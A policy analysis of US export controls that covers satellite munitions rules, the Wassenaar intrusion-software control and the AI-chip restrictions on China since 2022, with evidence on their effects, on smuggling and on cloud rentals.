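Van Atta and colleagues, who studied the question for the Defense Department, could not make a compelling case that export controls had caused the loss. They thought growing foreign skill and ordinary market swings explained it better. European governments had also invested directly in their commercial satellite makers. But the team warned that long licensing delays were recent and that their effect might not yet be visible in market data.

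### Slow answers and "ITAR-free" satellites

Officials refused only about 1% of the surveyed companies' munitions licence applications, so the companies complained mostly about delay. An American company needed approval for a technical assistance agreement before it could discuss technical details with a foreign customer. The average wait for approval rose from 52 days in 2003 to 106 in 2006.

Over those four years, companies blamed the munitions rules for $2.35 billion in lost sales, about a sixth of what they sold abroad. They had a reason to estimate high, but the figure leaves out business they never tried to win. Their trade association claimed $21 billion in lost satellite revenue from 1999 to 2009, as reported in SpaceWar's *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components* (2012). That is about $2 billion a year, more than three times the survey's annual rate.

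Compliance cost the industry about $49 million a year, or 0.1% of its sales. It cost the biggest contractors about 1% of their foreign sales, but the smallest suppliers nearly 8%. One small supplier told the Air Force Research Laboratory that it was leaving the space business, partly because some foreign customers refused to buy anything that needed a munitions licence.

Foreign competitors noticed. European companies began to advertise products as "ITAR-free", after the initials of the American munitions regulations, and more than a third of the surveyed companies reported some effect. The European Space Agency reportedly spent a year studying the American rules, which led to a redesign of one star tracker, an instrument that works out a satellite's orientation from the stars, with French parts in place of American ones. Thales Alenia Space, a French-Italian manufacturer, sold whole satellites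 as ITAR-free, and China launched several of them. (Some turned out to contain American parts after all, and Thales gave up the product line in 2013.)

This displacement harmed security as well as sales. American officials use licence applications to see who is buying what, and they lose that information when customers avoid American parts. There is only weak evidence that the large manufacturers lost much of the market because of the 1999 rules. The evidence of harm to small parts suppliers is stronger, though it comes mostly from the suppliers themselves.

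### Did the rules hold China back?

After a failure in August 1996, Long March rockets flew about 75 times in a row without another until 2009. The improvement began more than two years before the law took effect in 1999. It may have come from the American engineers' advice or from China's own work on quality, and the law could undo neither. In 2010 China made 15 launches, a national record and one more than the United States. The Departments of Defense and State acknowledged that China had made significant advances without legal access to American space technology.

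China might still have advanced faster with American parts. The two departments give one clear example of a sale the rules stopped. China tried to buy a complete set of working European imaging satellites, but failed because the satellites contained American technology. All of China's launches in 2010 were for its own programmes, so it earned nothing that year from launching foreign satellites. The munitions rules probably explain part of this, although a separate law passed after the Tiananmen Square killings also kept American satellites off Chinese rockets unless the president granted a waiver.

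Defense Department staff monitored more than 100 launches over about ten years and knew of no unauthorised transfer, but they may have missed some. Federal agencies identified at least 26 major cases since 2006 that linked China to the acquisition of controlled technology, including data on space launches. Those cases could mean that the controls were failing badly or that enforcement was working.

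CSIS's 2008 study *Health of the U.S. Space Industrial Base and the Impact of Export Controls*, which Chao co-chaired, was more critical. Thomas Young, another co-chair, argued in *Record Testimony* (2009) that the controls had sped up other countries' space programmes, citing India. India is a weak example because it launched a satellite on its own rocket in 1980 and faced separate American sanctions on its rocket programme in the 1990s. Chao said more cautiously that the controls might have slowed other countries or raised their costs but had not stopped them, and that they might have encouraged some that were at first happy to buy American. The 2008 study drew on the 2007 survey, and its working group included people from parts makers and the industry's trade association, so it does not independently confirm the industry's complaints.

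### How satellites came off the munitions list

Attempts to change the law in 2000, 2001 and 2004 failed. In 2009 Congress instead used section 1248 of that year's defence bill to ask the administration to assess the risks of moving satellites off the list. In an interim assessment in May 2011, the administration concluded that the risk of moving commercial communications satellites was manageable, according to SpaceWar's *Satellite Industry Applauds Interim Assessment Of Satellite Export Control Policy* (2011). The final report in 2012 extended this finding to less powerful imaging satellites and to most parts for both kinds of satellite.

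Some of the best evidence in that final report came from licences for satellite parts going to 36 close partners. The Defense Department reviewed 1,935 of these licences in 2011, approved 95.7% without conditions, and denied or returned only 0.3%. The two departments wanted to keep blocking satellite exports to China. Under their proposal, a European satellite with even one specially designed American connector would still need a licence to go there, and officials would normally refuse it.

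In a law signed in January 2013, Congress gave the president back the power to decide which export-control list satellites belong on. The law barred exports of any satellites and parts taken off the stricter list to China, North Korea and countries that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism. New rules published in May 2014 moved most commercial satellites and their parts to the Commerce list, with most of the changes taking effect that November. Military satellites and the sharpest imaging satellites stayed on the stricter list. A 2017 revision raised the permitted telescope width for most commercial imaging satellites from 35 to 50 centimetres. In 2024 the Commerce Department dropped licence requirements for some spacecraft going to Australia, Canada and Britain, and eased them for less sensitive parts going to about 40 countries.

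The reform looks like what Wiener calls a risk-superior change, since it removed paperwork for allies while keeping the ban on China. It is hard to tell whether it helped American companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014) came out three months before the new rules, too early to measure their effect. According to the Satellite Industry Association, the American share of manufacturing revenue was back above half by 2012, also before the reform. And since 2019 SpaceX has launched thousands of its own internet satellites, so the number of American-built satellites is no longer a good measure of exports.

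### A rule against hacking tools

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which began in 1996, is an agreement among 42 states to control exports of weapons and dual-use goods. Members settle the lists by consensus, and each then writes its own rules and issues its own licences. In December 2013 they added "intrusion software" to the lists, after researchers found that governments had used European spyware against dissidents around the time of the Arab uprisings. FinFisher, one of these products, was used against activists from Bahrain. The aim was to prevent repression, not a catastrophe, but the drafters faced a problem that also arises with rules on pathogens, which is that attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

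The definition covers software that evades monitoring tools or defeats a computer's protections, and that also either takes or changes data or alters a program's normal path so that the program runs instructions from outside. The drafters controlled the systems used to create, operate or deliver such software, and the technology for developing it. They did not control the software itself, because anyone who travelled with an infected laptop would then have become an exporter.

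The control on technology for developing intrusion software also covered the work of people who defend computers. A researcher who finds a security flaw usually writes a short program, called an exploit, to prove that the flaw is real. Many exploits get past a computer's protections and make a program run outside instructions, which fits the definition of intrusion software. If a researcher in Berlin explains to a company in California how her exploit works, she may be exporting controlled technology. An antivirus company could face the same problem when its offices in different countries shared information about a new attack. In the United States, the deemed-export rule would extend the control to sharing such information with foreign colleagues in the same room.

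Published information was exempt, but careful researchers keep a flaw private until the manufacturer has fixed it. The wording therefore burdened private reporting but not the riskier choice of publishing the flaw where criminals could also read it. This gave researchers an incentive to publish, though nobody has shown that they acted on it.

### The American draft and the exemptions

On 20 May 2015, the Commerce Department published a draft rule that would have required a licence to export the covered tools to any country except Canada. Officials would have refused licences by default for tools that supported attacks on unknown flaws. The department received more than 250 comments, most of them critical. Google warned that it might need tens of thousands of licences. Waiting weeks for permission would also defeat the purpose of a warning about a flaw that attackers were already using.

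By the end of July the department had promised to write a new version. In December, 125 members of Congress asked the White House to reconsider the policy, and in March 2016 the commerce secretary, Penny Pritzker, agreed to seek changes to the international text. The draft never took effect, so the harm to American researchers was mostly predicted. Japan's version of the rule had at least one documented chilling effect. Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a hacking contest in Tokyo in 2015 because its lawyers were unsure how to comply.

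The other Wassenaar members did not accept the main American proposals in 2016. In December 2017 they agreed to exempt two activities from the control on technology: "vulnerability disclosure", which means passing information about a flaw to those responsible for fixing it, and "cyber incident response", which means sharing information about an attack with those dealing with it. Security specialists, including Katie Moussouris, had joined the American delegation to help write the changes.

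The Commerce Department issued its own rule in October 2021, which took effect in March 2022. The rule adopted the exemptions and added a licence exception that lets companies export most other controlled security tools to most countries. Stricter limits apply to government customers in countries such as China and Russia.

The control did give some governments a way to act against spyware companies. In 2016 Italy revoked Hacking Team's broad export licence after leaked emails revealed sales to Sudan and other repressive governments. In 2023 German prosecutors charged former FinFisher managers with selling spyware to Turkey without a licence. But export licensing can't stop a sale that the licensing government wants to allow. Israel, which follows the Wassenaar lists but is not a member, approved exports by NSO Group, whose Pegasus spyware turned up on the phones of journalists and activists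 in many countries. In November 2021 the United States put NSO on the Entity List, which restricts American companies' sales to NSO but doesn't restrict NSO's sales to others.

### Why one correction took four times as long

The satellite rules lasted more than 15 years, from March 1999 to November 2014. The wording on intrusion software lasted four years, from December 2013 to December 2017, although American companies waited almost four more years for a final U.S. rule.

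The difference is partly legal, because Congress had written the satellite rule into law and only Congress could undo it. A member who voted to loosen it could be accused of helping China. Manufacturers pressed for change for over a decade, citing their own lost sales as the main evidence. Congress changed the law only after the Defense and State Departments concluded in writing that the old rule provided little security.

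The critics of the intrusion-software rule had an easier case to make. Independent researchers and large software companies both argued that it would weaken computer security, so the objection did not look like an attempt to protect profits. They also had a draft to criticise, because the Commerce Department invited public comment on one in 2015. American export rules are exempt from the usual duty to invite comment, and the department normally puts Wassenaar changes into force without doing so. The European Union adopted the original wording at the end of 2014, and researchers there worked under it for about four years.

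## Did US export controls cut China's access to AI chips?

When the Commerce Department restricted sales of AI chips to China on 7 October 2022, it put the rules into force without first publishing a draft and asked for comments afterwards. A year later, its export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), explained in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers acquire key chipmaking machines and stockpile parts.

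The rules covered the chips that developers use by the thousand to train AI models, and the machines for making those chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips.

### What the government wanted

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the rules in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). BIS justified them by saying that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to produce weapons (including weapons of mass destruction), speed up military planning and commit human rights abuses. In the 2023 revision, BIS put more weight on AI, arguing that AI models could improve the design and use of weapons, and that China wanted these models in order to overtake the United States and its allies militarily.

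Of the listed aims, only the one about weapons of mass destruction clearly concerns a catastrophic risk, and AI chips may matter less for it than for any of the others. China has had nuclear weapons since 1964. Every warhead type in the American arsenal dates from before 1992, when the fastest supercomputer was far slower than a single H100, Nvidia's best chip of 2022. The other aims mostly concern rivalry. Three weeks before the rules came out, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that in some technologies the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

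A rationale more closely tied to catastrophic risk came later. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, attributes it to Anthropic and many China hawks. They expect AI systems to help build their own successors soon, consider this dangerous, and say the United States can slow down only if China does too. The government did not give this reason when it announced the controls in 2022. Judging the controls by whether they gain time for safety therefore applies a test that the government did not set.

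### How the limits on chips work

Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it reached two limits. One was a computing power of 4,800, in the measure BIS now calls total processing performance (TPP). TPP is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. An H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. It does 8-bit operations twice as fast, which gives the same TPP.

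The other limit was on the speed of the links between chips, at 600 gigabytes a second. Developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and slower links make the chips spend more time waiting. Nvidia cut the link speed of its two best chips to 400 gigabytes a second and sold them in China as the A800 and H800. The H800 had the same TPP as the H100. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and reported that it set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage the traffic between chips.

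In October 2023 BIS dropped the link test, so the controls now covered any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, including the A800 and H800. The revision also added a test of "performance density", the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that this test was meant to prevent people from getting around the controls by combining many smaller chips that each stay below 4,800. If Nvidia cut an H100 into quarters, for example, each piece would have a TPP of about 3,960 but the same density as the whole chip, 19.4. The strictest tier covers any chip with a density of at least 5.92 and a TPP of at least 1,600.

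A lower tier covers weaker chips that can still train large AI systems, according to Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023). It applies to chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, met neither condition because its TPP of 2,368 was just below 2,400 and its density of 2.9 was just below 3.2.

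| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | TPP per square millimetre | Over the 2022 limits? | Over the 2023 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 19.4 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | 19.4 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

The H20 has only 15% of the H100's TPP, so the revision did force a real cut. But BIS no longer limited link speed, and neither test measured memory. Nvidia gave the H20 the H100's fast links and slightly faster memory. Running a finished model often depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic, and at some of that work the H20 beats the H100. (The government later restricted the H20 as well, then reversed course and allowed sales of the stronger H200.)

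### Machines and memory

Limits on chip sales would achieve little if China could make equally good chips itself. The 2022 rules therefore also required licences for supplies to Chinese factories that make advanced processors or memory. For processors, this applied to factories making chips with the three-dimensional transistors used at "16 or 14 nanometres" and below. (These labels no longer match a real dimension, but a smaller number means more transistors in the same area.) BIS said it would normally refuse licences for Chinese-owned factories. Americans also needed a licence to help such factories.

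ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest chip patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch government has not let it ship them to China. The Netherlands and Japan added controls on other chipmaking machines in 2023. Without extreme ultraviolet machines, SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, has to print its finest patterns with a longer wavelength, in several passes per layer, each of which takes time and can add defects. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing power, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the process that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses for Nvidia's newest chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects a twofold gap to last until 2030.

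Chipmaking machines are also easier to control than chips. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, which is otherwise sceptical of the controls, points out that the machines are heavy, few in number and hard to install and maintain. Factories make chips by the million, and smugglers can hide them in other equipment.

In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), memory chips stacked on top of one another beside the processor. A fast processor without it spends much of its time waiting for data. Three companies, two South Korean and one American, make nearly all of the world's supply. Before the rule took effect, Chinese firms had stockpiled more than 10 million stacks, enough for one to two million of Huawei's AI chips. BIS had tried to prevent this kind of stockpiling in 2022 by acting without notice.

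### How much computing power does China have?

The controls could keep the best chips out of China and still leave it with a lot of computing power, if Chinese firms make, smuggle or rent enough chips. They could also limit China's computing power without holding back its AI models much, because models also depend on data, ideas and skill. The evidence differs for access to the best chips, total computing power and the quality of AI models.

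The usual unit for computing power is the H100 equivalent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines it as a chip's peak speed at 8-bit operations divided by the H100's. This measure leaves out memory, interconnect and software, so it overstates how well Chinese chips with worse software perform.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records and production data that 72% of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of about seven to one. China's share includes domestically made chips but not the Nvidia chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries, which supplied an estimated 24% of China's computing power, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. Adding those would raise China's share to about 13% and lower the ratio to between five and six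 to one.

Estimates by owner are lower. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* put Chinese companies' share of the leading chips sold in recent years at just over 5% at the end of 2025, and found that the share had fallen over time. Tao's *China's AI compute centers* (2025) reports China's own figure for June 2025 as 788 exaflops (788 billion billion 16-bit operations a second), which equals about 800,000 H100s. Epoch AI's median estimate of the chips smuggled through 2025 is 660,000 H100 equivalents, roughly a third of China's total, which implies a total of about two million. The two totals may conflict less than they seem to, because they are six months apart and the official one probably leaves out smuggled chips. But the smuggling estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million, so any total that includes it is just as uncertain.

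The controls probably account for a good part of this gap, but nobody has isolated their effect. In late 2023 Nvidia said that China and the other countries affected by the new rule had recently brought in 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue. If China had kept buying at that rate, it might now have about twice its present share. But American technology companies have since greatly increased their spending, which would have reduced China's share even without the controls. Beijing has also pushed data centres to buy domestic chips, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* reports.

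The controls limit how quickly China adds to its stock of AI computing power, but the stock keeps growing, and it can grow rapidly even if China's share of the world total is low. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. A country that kept a constant 10% share of those sales would add about 2.5 times as much computing power each year as the year before.

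Training a leading model also takes many chips in one place. One of China's largest AI data centres, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, holds about 81,000 H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7% of the capacity of the largest American AI data centre.

### Huawei's chips

Huawei's most powerful AI chip, the Ascend 950DT, does about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. That gives it a TPP of about 8,000, half that of the H100 but more than three times that of the H20. Chinese engineers have designed a chip that BIS would not normally let Nvidia sell to China, although it arrives four years after the H100.

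Huawei cannot make enough AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million of all types in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. The gap in computing power is wider because Nvidia's chips are much faster. Huawei's chips would match 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4% of the 23 million that Nvidia's would match.

Even that output depends on foreign parts. Only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million chips use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Another 750,000 use a slower kind of memory, and the rest use stockpiled or smuggled HBM. Huawei's main chip of 2025 contained processors made by TSMC. CSIS says Huawei used shell companies to trick TSMC into making about two million of them. Epoch AI expects the HBM stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese HBM, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

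This is the best evidence that the controls work as designed, because Huawei is short of exactly the things they cover. But the evidence comes from a model, for which Epoch AI had to assume how much memory Chinese factories will make and what share Huawei will get. Even in a very optimistic scenario for 2030, in which China's capacity for HBM grows eighteenfold, Huawei's output came to only 12% to 18% of what Nvidia may produce in 2028.

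Software also holds back Chinese chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes it as bug-prone and poorly documented. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with Huawei's engineers on hand, and went back to Nvidia chips.

Others have since reported success. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, said in June 2026 that it had trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 domestic chips. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, checked whether this was plausible. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token (a word or piece of a word). LongCat uses about 48 billion parameters at a time and learned from 35 trillion tokens, so it needed about 10^25 operations. By his estimate, 50,000 older Huawei chips could do that in about 33 days. He found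 Meituan's account consistent but impossible to verify independently. LongCat performs much worse than the best models.

Cunningham also estimates that matching one Nvidia GB300 chip takes about three of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs when running a model, but eight to ten when training one. Huawei's chips are therefore much better substitutes for companies that run AI services than for those that develop leading models.

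### What Chinese developers say

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, never a lack of money. In November 2026, engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba said that research had repeatedly slowed over the previous year, partly for lack of computing power, according to the Hindustan Times article *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*. Moonshot had stopped taking new subscribers shortly after releasing its Kimi K3 model in July. DeepSeek limited the length of documents its chatbot would read to free more chips for training.

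Chinese developers have little reason to invent a chip shortage that makes their companies look weak, and they have acted as if it is real. But AI companies everywhere want more chips than they can get, so some of the shortage would exist without the controls. It also affects some Chinese companies more than others. The founder of a Chinese education company told the news agency AFP that firms building applications had hardly noticed it, because few of them train their own models, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*.

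### A small gap between models

The best Chinese models are much closer to the best American ones than the difference in computing power would suggest. *US vs China*, an anonymous web page that cites Stanford University's *AI Index*, puts the gap at 2.7 percentage points in 2026, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 in 2023. The comparison probably exaggerates the change, because the older figures match gaps on particular tests of knowledge and programming, while the new one appears to come from a ranking based on users' votes.

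In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. In the newsletter *AI*, technology commentator Parekh (2026) more recently put the lag at three to six months and suggested that it could grow to nine.

There are at least two explanations for such a small gap. One is that chips matter less than the policy assumes. Chinese developers have found ways to train good models with fewer operations, they read the same research as everyone else, and some train their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation). The other is that Chinese developers still got access to restricted chips. According to an expert in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, the White House says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia servers in Thailand. Stricter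 enforcement would widen the gap if such access is the main reason it is small, but would do little if chips matter less than the policy assumes.

Comparing the best models also leaves out much of what computing power is used for. Even if two countries' models are equally good, the one with seven times as much computing power can run more experiments and serve many more users.

None of this evidence shows whether the controls met the aims that BIS gave in 2022. Public data do not show whether China's weapons designers or military planners lack computing power. If they do, they could probably get priority over a chatbot company. China had reportedly built two of the world's fastest supercomputers with domestic chips by 2021, before the controls began.

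### Time bought, or rivals created?

The historian Chris Miller thinks the controls gave American companies a lasting advantage, and writes in *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem* that the 2022 decision "now looks prescient". *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations think tank, agrees and argues for keeping the controls. It claims that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would make less than half as much as Nvidia. This doesn't fit Epoch AI's later estimates, by which a hundred times Huawei's 2026 output would be 88 million H100 equivalents, almost four times what Nvidia is producing this year. But Huawei has no prospect of growing nearly that fast, so the conclusion still holds even though the figure doesn't fit.

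In the CSIS article, Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell call the controls "at best a short-term palliative". They argue that the controls briefly set China back but also led it to redouble its efforts to replace foreign technology. They point to the memory maker CXMT, whose share of the world market grew from almost nothing to 5% in five years. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, likewise argues that China should stay dependent on American chips. He could be right, even though Nvidia would profit from that dependence.

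Chinese AI chips are replacing Nvidia's in China. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has dropped below 60% and that Chinese firms have delivered 1.65 million AI chips. It is less clear that the 2022 controls caused this shift. China set up a national fund for its chip industry in 2014, and the United States began cutting off Huawei in 2019. Mike Kuiken, vice chair of a congressional commission on China, told The Wall Street Journal (republished by the Hindustan Times) that China had already decided not to depend on foreign technology. Showing that the controls sped up the shift would require comparing the growth of controlled kinds of chip with that of kinds China could still buy freely.

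Both camps could be right about different periods, since the controls may hold China back for several years but leave it with a stronger chip industry afterwards. Rhodium's scenarios suggest it is too early to say which effect will be larger. With strict enforcement, the ratio of American to Chinese computing power doubles from 6 to 12 in 2027. By 2030 it is 17 if China's own chip production grows slowly, but only 5 if it grows quickly. The evidence so far better supports the view that the controls delay China, at least until about 2028, but it does not show whether anyone has used that time to reduce a catastrophic risk.

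Huawei's output in 2027 and 2028 should help settle the dispute, because it will show how many chips China can make with its own memory once the stockpile is gone. DeepSeek is also reportedly training its next main model, V5, on Huawei chips. If V5 comes close to the best American models, the controls will have become much less effective at limiting AI training in China.

A rule from November 2026 requires foreign data centres to get a licence before renting significant computing power to Chinese firms, and existing suppliers have until February 2027 to comply. American developers also moved against distillation that month, so if the gap between Chinese and American models then widens, it will be hard to tell which change caused it. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) cites a CNBC report that the two together could widen the gap through 2027.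 If the gap does not widen, chips probably matter less to the quality of the best models than supporters of the policy assume.

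## What side effects did the chip controls have, and how were the rules changed?

After the American controls of October 2022, China's purchases of foreign chipmaking machines grew sharply. Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino report in *Throwing sand in the chips* (2026) that China spent nearly twice as much on imported machines in December 2023 as a year earlier. Most of the increase was in machines from Europe, Japan and Singapore.

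### More machines from Europe and Japan

The three researchers, writing for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, wanted to know how much of this growth the controls had caused. They collected monthly export figures from January 2017 to August 2024 for the United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia. The figures cover 32 customs categories of wafers, chipmaking equipment and chips. They studied four rounds of American controls between June 2020 and November 2023, leaving out rules that named individual companies such as Huawei.

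Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. Suppose exports of controlled machines to China rise by half. Demand for those machines may have grown everywhere, so the researchers look at exports of the same machines to other countries. China's chip industry may also have been booming, so they look at exports of uncontrolled chip products to China. They attribute to the controls only the change that these two trends don't explain.

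| Exports to China | Estimated effect of the American controls |
|---|---|
| American chips | −21.6% |
| American equipment | No clear change |
| Equipment from the other six exporters | +66.2% |
| of which EU | +139% |
| of which Singapore | +94% |
| of which Japan | +65% |
| of which Taiwan | −37.7% |
| Taiwanese chips | −25.8% |

The fall in American chip exports just misses the usual standard of statistical significance. A second method, which counts only trade that continued, shows a clearer fall of 36%. The rise in equipment from the other exporters is much more certain and was worth about $11.45 billion a year.

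American equipment exports fell only slightly, from $6.4 billion in 2022 to $5.9 billion in 2023 according to CSIS's *Collateral Damage*, so those extra sales did not simply replace American ones. Chinese factories bought more machines in total, probably in part to stock up before other governments joined the controls. The timing fits this explanation, since the increase became clear only about eight months after a control took effect and was larger after the November 2023 round (74%) than after the October 2022 one (28%).

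The United States had asked its allies to close the gap. The Netherlands and Japan announced their own controls in March 2023. Japan's took effect in July and the Netherlands' in September. BIS then widened its list of restricted machines, apparently to match theirs, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). But the allies' announcements gave Chinese buyers months of warning, which BIS had deliberately avoided giving in 2022, so they may have increased purchases at first. The study's data end in August 2024, too early to show whether purchases fell once the allied controls had been in place for some time.

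The study also cannot show how much of the 66% rise was forbidden equipment, because customs categories do not separate the most advanced machines from those that make older chips. Much of it was probably legal. China's government was also paying for new chip factories, and if it favoured the machines that the United States had restricted, the estimated effect of the controls would wrongly include the effect of that spending. Allowing for changes in Chinese demand for broader groups of products reduced the estimated rise to about 37%, which was still statistically significant.

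The American chip figure is also a poor measure of AI chip exports, because TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan and many of them never count as American exports. The 25.8% fall in Taiwan's chip exports may be closer to what the policy was meant to achieve, although it too covers all kinds of chip.

### What American companies lost

Crosignani, Han and colleagues studied American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls. According to CSIS's summary of a version of the study that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York released in 2024, the suppliers dropped those customers and did not replace them with others in China or allied countries. They also avoided Chinese companies that no rule had targeted. Their revenue, profits, bank credit and employment fell, but their capital spending held steady.

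CSIS links these losses to the October 2022 announcement and says that the affected companies lost 2.5% of their market value, or $130 billion. The link is doubtful because those figures imply that the companies were worth $5.2 trillion, far more than the whole American chip industry at the time. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* describes the same research as covering American export controls in all industries since 1997, which fits the numbers better. The study is good evidence that export controls hurt suppliers, but $130 billion is not a reliable estimate of the cost of the chip rules.

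In the second CSIS article, Andreas Schumacher examined whether companies that lost Chinese sales cut back on research. He sorted 30 leading chip companies by what their managers had told investors about the controls, and compared the two years before each control with the two years after. After the 2019 restrictions on Huawei, research spending rose by about 30% at both affected and unaffected companies. After October 2022, it rose by 68% at affected companies and 27% at the others. Patent filings also grew faster at affected companies after 2019 (21% against 12%), but applications take 18 months to become public, so he had no patent data for the 2022 controls.

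The controls did not cause the extra research. The companies that sell the controlled chips, which are used in AI data centres, were enjoying an enormous boom, and Schumacher himself offers this as one explanation. The boom could hide a real loss, because nobody knows how much those companies would have spent on research if they had also had Chinese revenue. Bonnet and colleagues also cite a study with the opposite result, in which American suppliers of controlled products became less innovative and the targeted Chinese companies became more so. The controls may therefore have harmed American innovation, but not enough to show up in the leading companies' research budgets.

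The controls did hurt sales of individual products. In 2025 Nvidia warned of a $5.5 billion write-down after the government restricted its H20 chip, according to Trend's Slovak news report *Podiel Nvidie na čínskom trhu za štyri roky klesol o takmer polovicu*. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years and called the controls a failure. Huang had an obvious commercial interest in criticizing the controls, and some of that fall reflects China's own push for domestic chips.

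### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents smuggled into China through 2025 is very uncertain, and trade statistics barely help to check it. Bonnet and colleagues found no unusual rise in American chip exports to Southeast Asia, but smugglers often move AI chips inside servers, which customs officers count as computers rather than chips.

Court cases account for a tiny part of Epoch AI's estimate. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. At roughly $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, less than 1% of the estimate. Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025, alleging that they had lied to server suppliers about who would use the equipment.

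The most prominent allegation is that Megaspeed passed restricted Nvidia chips to China, which the company denies. Megaspeed is a Singapore company that runs data centres in Southeast Asia and was a large Nvidia customer. American officials have investigated it since 2024, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, according to a government statement reported in CBS News' *Trump administration adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist after Jensen Huang scandal*. The Commerce Department did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List, its blacklist of foreign companies, until 23 November 2026, 17 months later. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said other agencies had wanted the listing for months, "but Commerce has the pen". Commerce and the Justice Department responded that they had requested Nvidia's sales records, checked a site and interviewed people.

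Huang had already resigned on 12 November after press reports about his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, and Nvidia's board had reinstated him on 23 November after President Trump intervened. American intelligence agencies reportedly believe the executive was a Chinese intelligence asset. China denies this, according to Engadget's *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*. None of this establishes that Nvidia knowingly supplied smugglers, or that the relationship affected any sale.

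BIS had already responded to smuggling in October 2023, when it extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to 43 countries that smugglers might use as stopovers. The 43 did not include Singapore or Malaysia, where much of the suspected diversion took place.

### Chips rented abroad

A Chinese company that cannot buy a chip can rent one in another country. The export rules allowed this, because BIS had long advised that they covered only goods, software and technology, and that providing computing capacity was a service. After 2022, data centres in Southeast Asia rented more and more capacity to Chinese customers.

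The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that such rentals could supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. In *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips after Nvidia row*, Singh cites these figures from a Nikkei Asia report. For the forecast to come true, the ratio of rented to domestic computing power would have to rise by 50% during 2027, from 1:3 to 1:2.

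Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote on X that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Minimax and Ant Group had all developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which cannot legally be exported to China. His post is weaker evidence than a court finding or a company's own account, and even if true, it doesn't establish whether the companies rented or smuggled the chips.

The United States can't cut off access to a chip that has been smuggled into China. A rented chip stays in a country that the United States can pressure, and its operator can cut off the customer. Renting would therefore be safer if the government wanted to let Chinese developers use some American chips and still be able to stop them later. The developers know they could be cut off, which gives them a reason to keep buying from Huawei.

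### Rare earths and other retaliation

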